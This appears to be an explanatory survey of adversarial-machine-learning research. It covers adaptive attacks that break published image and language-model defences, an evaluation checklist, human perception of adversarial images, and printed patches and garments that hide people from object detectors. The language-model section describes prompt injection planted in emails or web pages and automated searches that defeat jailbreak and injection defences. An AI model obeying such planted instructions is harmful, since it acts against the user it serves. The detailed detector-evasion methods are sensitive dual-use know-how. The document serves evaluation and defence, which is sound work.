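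One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any single point is misleading. The designers intended this effect, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined the method with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

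Another defence added noise to the input and checked whether the model's scores shifted. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. Standard attacks are fairly easy to catch this way, because they produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary between classes or labelled with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its raw scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. After they also allowed for the added noise, every altered image fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them.

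One complicated defence sampled random numbers while classifying, and it misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could defeat it without any mathematics by submitting the image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have broken all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

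### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard attack can expose the worst errors, even if the best attack has to be designed by hand. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to a fixed step size and to a loss that gives no gradient when the model is very confident. Their version starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It can also use a different loss, which divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so large scores no longer make the gradient vanish.

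Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack, combines two versions of projected gradient descent with an attack that seeks the smallest change that fools the model and one that uses no gradients. Users do not have to tune any of the four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for all but two they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The drop was usually ten percentage points or less, but it was larger for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible.

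*RobustBench* (2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The second figure can include results from the hand-made attacks that Tramèr and colleagues considered essential.

The best defences have improved a great deal since 2017 but are still far from solving the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a top robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 8 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, with half that limit, the best figure is 62.12%. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024.

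Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary model labels 99.5% correctly, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could compare every robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a very similar design, the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

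*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but that it scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kind of change used in training.

### The same mistake with language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences for language models. Some aim to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, a web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

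In most of the attacks, a program proposed inputs, scored the model's responses, kept what worked and tried again. In one version, a second language model wrote the inputs and was trained on the scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model generated variations on the most successful inputs so far. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

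Two of the defences add cues to the prompt, one by marking the text the model should trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. The automated search raised the rates above 95%, and people in the contest found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

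Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. However, they followed each original paper's test procedure, so their figures cannot be used to rank the defences. They also allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, so the results show that determined attackers can break these defences, but not how much computing power they would need.

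Automated attacks are less reliable on text than on images because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and changing one word can alter the model's response unpredictably. Human experts still often do better than automated attacks. A language-model defence that has survived only automated attacks has therefore passed a weaker test than an image defence that has survived PGD.

### Why the error recurs

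Running a fixed set of known attacks takes little effort and makes results easy to compare, but it tests only whether a defence stops attacks invented for earlier systems. Designers who test on the set repeatedly can also end up tuning the defence to it. Re-using an attack that broke an older defence has much the same weakness, even if researchers call it adaptive.

Weak searches are another cause. The ICLR study included a randomised defence that its designers had tested with a single gradient step. On language models, a proper search can take hundreds of thousands of queries, so researchers may be tempted to stop early or to run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

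Both problems are worse because defenders usually test their own defences. A failed attack gives the same result whether the cause is a programming error or a good defence, and a designer who hopes the defence works has little reason to keep looking. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you must not fool yourself" and advise designers to try as hard as they can to break a defence once they have finished it. Outsiders can do this too, but it is slow. For the ICLR study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

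### A checklist for evaluations

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist drawn from evaluations that had gone wrong. Its main items are:

- State the threat model precisely, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Attack the complete defence with attacks adapted to it, and change the loss function where necessary.
- Release the code and the trained model.
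- Report accuracy on unaltered inputs. If the defence can refuse to classify an input, show how often it refuses legitimate ones.
- Check that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, that a larger limit gives more successes, and that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the limit is very large.
- Plot the success rate against the perturbation limit.
- Try attacks that use no gradients, attacks transferred from a similar model, and at least 10,000 samples of random noise per image. If any of these beats the white-box attack, the gradient is probably misleading.
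- Average over any randomness in the defence, and find smooth substitutes for steps that have no slope.
- Check that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate, and report all the attack's settings.
- Try a new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken, to confirm that the attack works.
- Count a defence as beaten on an image if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

The last item can greatly change a result. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Reporting each attack separately gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both will fool the model on all 100.

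Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the list mindlessly, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. The list is more useful for finding flaws in an evaluation than for showing that it is sound.

### From a model to a product

Running a digital attack over a test set gives an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy under the stated limit and level of access. Such experiments are also good for explaining failures, since researchers can remove one part of a defence at a time and repeat the attack exactly.

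The result applies to a product only if the attacker controls the data that reaches the model, as someone might by uploading an image file to a website to get past a spam filter. Even then, the product may resize or compress the image first. Kurakin and colleagues note that even rounding pixel values to the usual 256 levels can undo some attacks that look for the smallest possible change.

A defence that fails a white-box test may still help when attackers cannot see the model. The denoiser that fell to 0% had stopped most of the black-box attacks in the competition. Carlini and colleagues caution against relying on this, because a method is hard to keep secret for long. They would accept a secret that, like an encryption key, the defender can easily replace and an attacker cannot work out by querying the system.

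High robust accuracy is just as hard to apply to a product, because it measures resistance only to small pixel changes. A robust model also doesn't necessarily sort images as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) indicates.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each language-model defence on its own, but a product may combine several defences and require a person to approve risky actions. A 95% success rate against one defence therefore does not measure how often an attacker could make such a product send a user's private files to a stranger.

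## Experiments comparing how people and machines read adversarial images

Experiments show that people and networks respond to some of the same features in adversarial images, but much less than the first such experiments suggested. Many people had taken the first adversarial examples as proof that machine vision has nothing in common with human vision, but for several years hardly anyone collected the evidence about people needed to support that conclusion.

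### Meaningless patterns with confident labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images with an evolutionary algorithm. It altered images at random, ran them through AlexNet and kept the highest-scoring image so far for each of 1,000 classes. In one version, every pixel could change separately, and the results looked like television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

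After 5,000 rounds, the regular patterns had a median confidence of 88%, similar to that for ordinary photographs. Static had a median of only 22% after 20,000 rounds, although the program found static that scored at least 99% for 45 classes. The paper called such images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that many of the patterns contained some features of the class they were assigned to. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A classifier only has to learn what separates one class from another, so a few distinctive details can be enough for a high score. It also has to divide all possible images among its classes, and the vast majority of those images look nothing like a photograph. An image can therefore be deep inside the region the classifier labels "starfish"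 and still be far from any picture of a starfish.

### Can people guess the machine's label?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could work out a machine's labels from details in the images. They ran eight experiments online with about 1,800 people. They told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers, and in most of the experiments asked them to guess its answer for each image. The first experiment showed each of 48 evolved patterns with the machine's label and a label taken from another pattern. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

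For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people did better than chance, but not how often people agreed with the machine. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated the average agreement from the same data.

| Task | People | Share who beat chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
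| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 161 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: find the image that matches a label, from 8 | 167 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: guess the machine's wrong answer | 164 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 195 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
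| Rendered 3D objects with altered surfaces | 368 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

In the tests with 48 labels, participants counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it once were also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing if everyone had guessed at random. None of the 335 people who took these two tests matched the machine on at least half the images. The high percentages are good evidence that the agreement was not luck, but little evidence of how much agreement there was.

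Agreement also varied greatly between images. It was no better than chance for 21 of the 48 patterns, while a few looked like the objects AlexNet classified them as, such as a chainlink fence.

### Changing the answers and the images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out wrong answers. To test this, they showed 200 people ten of the patterns with four possible labels each. People chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels shared visible features with the pattern, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a bright orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence, the wrong labels with shared features were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which AlexNet could also have chosen from its 1,000 classes.

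People's accuracy also depended on the choice of image. For the same ten classes, people did far better than chance on the patterns an earlier group had rated most like the class, and worse than chance on those rated least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets. In another experiment, the researchers used a gradient attack to make new static images and asked people which of three matched a set of photographs. People did no better than chance on any of the images.

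The last of the five experiments used 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the wrong labels were tempting, a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time, while two networks agreed more than 90% of the time. If people and networks relied on the same features, people should also have chosen the labels that so many networks gave.

Some of these design choices lowered agreement, just as Zhou and Firestone's random labels had raised it. The researchers chose wrong labels that suited the image, and before the last experiment they removed any pattern that looked like a real example of its class. Neither paper therefore supports a single figure for human-machine agreement. But the networks had to choose among all 1,000 labels, including the tempting ones, and people could not match the networks' choices even in an easier version of that test.

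Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people could decipher every kind of adversarial image. In one well-known example, tiny changes to every pixel in a photograph of a panda caused a network to call it a gibbon. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered photograph, but thought this might reflect the limits of human eyesight more than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

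### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Researchers can look for a weak effect by making the task hard enough that people sometimes get it wrong even without that effect. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise. Participants had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage.

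The researchers had altered the photographs to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. They were visible, but people with unlimited time would generally still give the picture its original label.

For comparison, the researchers turned some of the alterations upside down before adding them to the photographs. This kept the amount of noise the same but almost never changed a test network's answer. People made more mistakes with the original alterations than with the upside-down ones, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes. In another test, both of the answers people could choose from were wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attack's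 target class more than half the time in all three groups, which is hard to explain by poor image quality alone.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an effect size for what is probably the same data, since their first experiment has the same design and the same number of people in every group. The alterations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than upside-down alterations did. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the results, was 0.66, a medium effect. However, in a separate test with no time limit, people also made more mistakes on the altered cats and dogs, 13.5% compared with 8.9%. Some of the effect may have come from noise covering important parts of the picture.

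### Longer viewing and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with almost 400 people, that removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

In one of these experiments, participants compared two copies of a photograph of, for example, an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked which copy was more cat-like in some rounds and which was more truck-like in others. Someone who preferred the sharper or less noisy copy would have picked the same one for both questions, so such a preference could not explain the results.

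On average, people picked the copy that the networks favoured about 55% to 57% of the time. With changes of 2 levels, they picked it 52% of the time (d = 0.18), a real but very small effect of two extra choices in every hundred. At that level of change, a network that had played no part in making the images picked the same copy 85.3% of the time. People made few mistakes when naming the pictures, even with changes of 16 levels.

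The type of network used to alter the images mattered more. The researchers compared convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, with self-attention networks, which can directly relate distant parts of it. When people chose between copies made with each type, they picked the self-attention copy about 60% to 63% of the time (d = 0.91). The self-attention alterations tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people's preferences correlated weakly with edge strength.

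### Training on images that look mislabelled

Shared responses would make sense if adversarial changes carried real information about the class they aim at. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

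E [ y × f(x) ] > 0

so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if this is still true after the worst permitted change δ:

E [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, it still separates the two classes, but a shift of 3 can make it indicate the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if it is useful on ordinary images but an attacker can make it misleading in this way. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using such features.

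In one experiment, researchers altered every training photograph slightly so that a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labeled a deer. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
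|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, despite having the lowest figures. If every cat is labelled as a deer, a network that learns what cats visibly look like will misclassify real cats as deer. The new network could therefore do well only by learning from the alterations.

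This would also help explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the altered pictures were also the easiest to fool with attacks built on the original network.

### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical of the mislabelling experiment but independently replicated it, so the disagreement was over what the result meant.

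Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the attack had also added robust features to the pictures. A simple classifier that used only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labelled set, so leaked robust features explain part of that result. Goh compares this score with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. On the set with consistent wrong labels, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so there was no sign of leakage.

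Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful features. The method searches for a change that fools one network while ten others still give the right answer. These changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on pictures altered this way, with consistent wrong labels, scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs because it had learned the wrong labels, as one would normally expect.

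Another objection was that the alterations might not be needed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs was 49.7% accurate on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. For example, a network that has learned to link green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field "frog", and the new network can learn the same link.

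In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that this passing on of features was what they had proposed. They also pointed out that a new network learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's pictures, even though those pictures also carried a network's wrong labels, so leaked labels cannot be the whole explanation. They denied claiming that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The narrower claim, that standard attacks often exploit such features, held up well in the exchange. Researchers continue to propose other causes, such as superposition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

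If non-robust features were the main difference between people and networks, adversarial training should make networks much more like people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with four robust models, 60 people and 1,008 images, each made so that two of the models confidently disagreed about it. People's answers were consistent with one another, but none of the models agreed with them more often than chance. The result shows that a robust model can confidently disagree with people on many images, but because these images were chosen to cause disagreement, it does not show how the models compare with people on ordinary photographs.

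### When "fooled" is the right word

A system can be fooled only if there is a right answer. Elsayed and colleagues took the right answer to be the label people had given the original photograph, and assumed that their small changes left that label correct. By this standard, a network that calls an altered photograph of a cat a dog has been fooled. A person who picks one of two omelette photographs as slightly more cat-like has been influenced but not fooled, because that question has no right answer.

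Evolved patterns differ because they have no correct label. AlexNet had to choose one of its 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these", so its error in labelling a round golden blob a bagel was mostly the 99% confidence. Zhou and Firestone compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, a distinction the classifier's labels could not express.

A network that relies on non-robust features is harder to describe as fooled, because those features do predict the labels in its training data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features themselves if they could recognise them. Even if they would, a network that labels an altered image of a cat "dog" has still given a wrong answer to anyone who needs it to find cats.

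## Printed patches and clothing that hide people from cameras

In experiments, patterns printed by several research groups have made object detectors miss the person holding or wearing them. The success rates depend heavily on the detector, the distance to the camera and what the testers count as a detection.

Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues explain in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) that tiny changes rarely survive printing and filming, so physical attacks use large, visible patterns. Most of these attacks target either the YOLO family of detectors, which find and name objects in a single pass, or Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region.

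### Training the first patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a pattern for a cardboard square about 40 cm wide, which a person holds in front of the body. The patch had to work on people who vary in clothing, size and pose, whereas earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look much the same.

The target was YOLOv2, which divides an image into a grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that it contains any object, and a class score for each type of object, such as "person". A 416 by 416 pixel image produces a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 boxes. To hide someone, the patch has to lower the score of every box that would otherwise reveal them.

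Thys and colleagues started with a patch of random colours and repeated these steps:

1. Run the detector on photographs of pedestrians to find the people.
2. Alter the current patch at random and paste it onto each person, always at the same position within the box.
3. Run the detector on the patched photographs and compute the loss.
4. Calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and adjust the patch to reduce it.

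The random alterations imitate what happens to a printed patch in front of a camera. The program rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, resized it, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise. A pattern that works only when it is upright and evenly lit does badly on average, so the search moves away from it.

The loss has three parts:

L = α × L_nps + β × L_tv + L_obj

The constants α and β, which the researchers set by trial, control how much the first two parts count.

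- **Printability.** L_nps = Σ min |p − c|, where p is the colour of a patch pixel, the minimum is over a set of printable colours c, and the sum is over all pixels. A colour that the printer can reproduce exactly adds nothing, and one far from every printable colour adds a lot.
- **Smoothness.** L_tv = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²), which compares each pixel with the neighbours below it and to its right. It penalises speckled patterns, whose detail a camera would probably blur.
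- **Objectness.** L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Reducing the maximum pushes down whichever box is currently most likely to give the person away.

Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the class score for "person" instead of the objectness score, or lowering the product of the two. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

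### Pasted patches and a printed one

The researchers measured recall on test photographs, using a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Trained to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Trained to lower the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The noise patch is an important control because covering part of a body makes a person harder to detect. It lowered recall by about 13 percentage points and the best patch lowered it by 74, so the best patch's pattern accounts for about 61 points of the drop.

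These figures are for patches pasted into photographs by the same procedure as in training. The test treated YOLOv2's own boxes on the unpatched photographs as the correct answers, or ground truth, so the 100% in the first row is true by definition. The test left out anyone YOLOv2 had missed in the original photographs and counted any false box as a person. The table shows how much the patch changed the detector's output, but not what share of the real people the detector found.

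The evidence for the printed patch consists of example footage, which shows that the patch can hide someone from YOLOv2. Thys and colleagues wrote that it seemed to work "quite well" if the person held it in the right position, but they did not count trials or successes, so the patch's success rate is unknown. They also acknowledged that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### Allowing for folds in a T-shirt

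Cloth wrinkles as its wearer moves, which distorts a pattern in ways that rotation and resizing do not imitate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured these distortions. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it and tracked how the corners of the squares moved from frame to frame. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for bending a flat image smoothly. It moves a point at position (φ, ψ) in each direction by

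Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

Here rᵢ is the distance from the point to the i-th tracked corner, and the researchers solved for the constants a and c from the observed movements. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bends. During training, the program applied these distortions to the pattern before feeding it to the detector.

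For the physical test, Xu and colleagues filmed 24 new videos with a phone. In each, one person wore the shirt and walked with one or two others in ordinary clothes. The attack succeeded in 57% of frames against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN. Shirts designed without modelling the cloth's folds succeeded in only 37% and 26%. The full method had reached 74% and 61% in digital tests.

Xu and colleagues also tested the earlier patch, which succeeded in only 18% of frames against YOLOv2. They retrained it on their own videos with the published code, changed its size and printed it on a shirt instead of cardboard, so the test did not directly repeat the original demonstration. The result is good evidence that a pattern designed for a flat board works poorly on cloth, but little evidence of how well it works on a board. The confidence threshold was 0.7, so a detector that found the wearer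 with a confidence of 0.6 counted as fooled. Both shirts would probably have done worse at the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used.

The new shirt worked best when the wearer was within about 4 metres of the camera and turned no more than 20 degrees away from it. Its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view, and was 32% when the wearer sat down. The average success rate was 57%, which means the detector still found the wearer in 43% of frames, so a surveillance system that raises an alarm after a single detection would have many chances to catch someone walking past.

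A shirt designed to fool either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other detector in only 10% to 13% of digital tests. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a pattern against both, giving more weight to whichever was harder to fool. This pattern fooled YOLOv2 53% of the time and Faster R-CNN 47% of the time, well below the digital results for patterns trained against a single detector.

### The "invisibility cloak" and transfer between detectors

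Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, studied transfer more systematically. They explain that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap one person. The software normally keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it, so if an attack suppresses the best box, the next best takes its place. Their loss adds up a penalty for every candidate box:

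L = Σ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

A positive score Sᵢ means the detector has found something. Scores below −1 incur no penalty, so the search concentrates on the boxes that could still reveal the person.

Wu and colleagues trained patches on 10,000 photographs from COCO, a large set of labelled everyday scenes, and pasted them onto people in other images. The table gives some of the resulting average precision (AP) figures for detecting people. Lower AP means a stronger attack.

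| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | A version of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Trained on the same Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The patches transferred well in this test. The one trained on YOLOv2 lowered Faster R-CNN's score slightly more than the patch designed for that detector. However, a plain grey rectangle lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 32 points, more than half of the total drop, just by covering people up.

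The researchers then printed posters and took 630 photographs at 15 locations. They counted a full success only if the detector drew no box for the person, and a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person. The trained posters still worked better than the control posters, but by a smaller margin than in the digital tests. The best poster was much less effective when held upside down, which suggests that its pattern exploited something specific in the detector rather than acting only as a visual distraction.

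To learn why printing weakened the attack, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls", printed photographs of people that they dressed in small paper patches and photographed again. The dolls had no real wrinkles or changing poses, yet the patches worked only slightly better on them than on the posters. The researchers concluded that most of the loss in effectiveness came from the imaging process, including the camera's processing and image compression.

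Clothing was a harder test. In 360 photographs taken at ten locations, sweatshirts with patterns trained against YOLOv2 fooled that detector about half the time but did not work well against others. Average precision (AP) made the clothing look more effective than the success rates did, because a detector that found the wearer often drew several fragmentary boxes, which lowered its AP.

Wu and colleagues also disagree with Xu and colleagues about whether simulating folds in the cloth during training helps. Wu and colleagues' patterns did worse when trained with simulated folds, probably because the added distortion made it harder to find an effective pattern. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues crumpled their patterns at random, whereas Xu and colleagues used folds measured from a real shirt.

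### Patterns that cover the whole garment

A patch on the chest also loses its effect when the wearer turns and the camera sees only a piece of it. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a texture that covers a whole garment and is meant to work even when only a piece of it is visible. They trained a network to generate such textures, then searched for the best tile that could repeat without a visible seam. During the search, the program cut pieces from random positions, including across the joins between tiles, so the pattern could not depend on the camera seeing one particular part.

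In a digital test on YOLOv2, the original patch by Thys and colleagues reduced average precision (AP) from 100% to 35%. Random pieces taken from a tiling of that patch reduced AP only to 83%, while random pieces of the new texture reduced it to 36%.

For the physical test, three people turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The researchers averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. T-shirts designed to fool YOLOv2 succeeded 74% of the time and those designed to fool Faster R-CNN 93%, compared with 9% and 0% for a texture of random colours. The YOLOv2 shirt worked almost every time from the front and back but less well from the side. Its success rate fell from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres. The amount of visible cloth also mattered, with a dress reaching 89% and a skirt only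 29%.

Hu and colleagues obtained the 70% result for YOLOv3 after halving the size of the video frames before passing them to the detector. YOLOv3 has separate branches for large, medium and small objects. The pattern probably disabled mainly the medium branch, and the people in the original frames were too large for that branch. Someone walking past a camera could not normally resize the images inside the system.

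Transfer between detectors was also uneven. Shirts designed for YOLOv2 never fooled Faster R-CNN, but those designed for Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv2 62% of the time. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite when they pasted patterns into photographs, with patches trained on YOLO detectors transferring better. The studies used different measures, and only the shirt results came from real clothes, so neither finding is a safe general rule.

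Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *InvisibiliTee*, also designed an all-over T-shirt pattern, using fashion photographs with marked outlines to fit it to each garment. They tested it digitally on 14 detectors, where AP without the attack ranged from 54% to 66%. A pattern trained on Faster R-CNN reduced AP to below 24% on 11 of them, several of which are close relatives of Faster R-CNN, but AP stayed above 43% on the other three. They compared the pattern with people's original clothes, not with another all-over print, so part of the drop may come from the unusual clothing. For the printed shirt, they showed example images but gave no success rate.

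### How much of the person a box must cover

Testers need a rule for deciding whether a box counts as detecting a person. Most use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detector's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A box around the top half of the correct box has an IoU of 0.5, and one around the top quarter has an IoU of 0.25. If the rule requires an IoU above 0.5, a confident "person" box around only someone's head and shoulders counts as a miss, even though the detector has clearly detected that someone is there.

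In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) showed how much this rule can matter. They dressed computer models of people in various patterns, ran Faster R-CNN on the images and calculated the attack success rate at four IoU thresholds.

| Pattern | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.02% | 1.02% | 1.04% | 1.10% |
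| Repeated patch, method of Thys and colleagues | 69.33% | 72.27% | 75.80% | 85.97% |
| Texture from the 2022 study | 1.44% | 21.73% | 87.05% | 99.98% |
| New camouflage pattern | 95.18% | 99.21% | 99.40% | 99.52% |

The 2022 texture looked nearly perfect at the usual threshold of 0.5 but almost never worked at 0.01, because the detector was still drawing boxes on the person, only in the wrong place or at the wrong size. Four of the texture's designers helped write this correction. The earlier physical tests had also used a threshold of 0.5, so the 93% against Faster R-CNN may include many people whom the detector had found but boxed badly. Because a threshold of 0.01 can count stray boxes as detections, Hu and colleagues used 0.1 for their other tests.

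Their own pattern imitates ordinary camouflage. Each colour has a set of control points, and a pixel at position x receives colour i with a probability proportional to

wᵢ(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − bᵢⱼ‖ / α)

where bᵢⱼ is the position of the colour's j-th control point and α sets how sharply the colours separate. A pixel therefore usually takes the colour of the nearest points, which produces solid blobs. Moving the points reshapes the blobs gradually, so a gradient search can improve the pattern while it still looks like camouflage. When 93 people rated pictures of shirts for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 7, this one averaged 4.89, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary designs.

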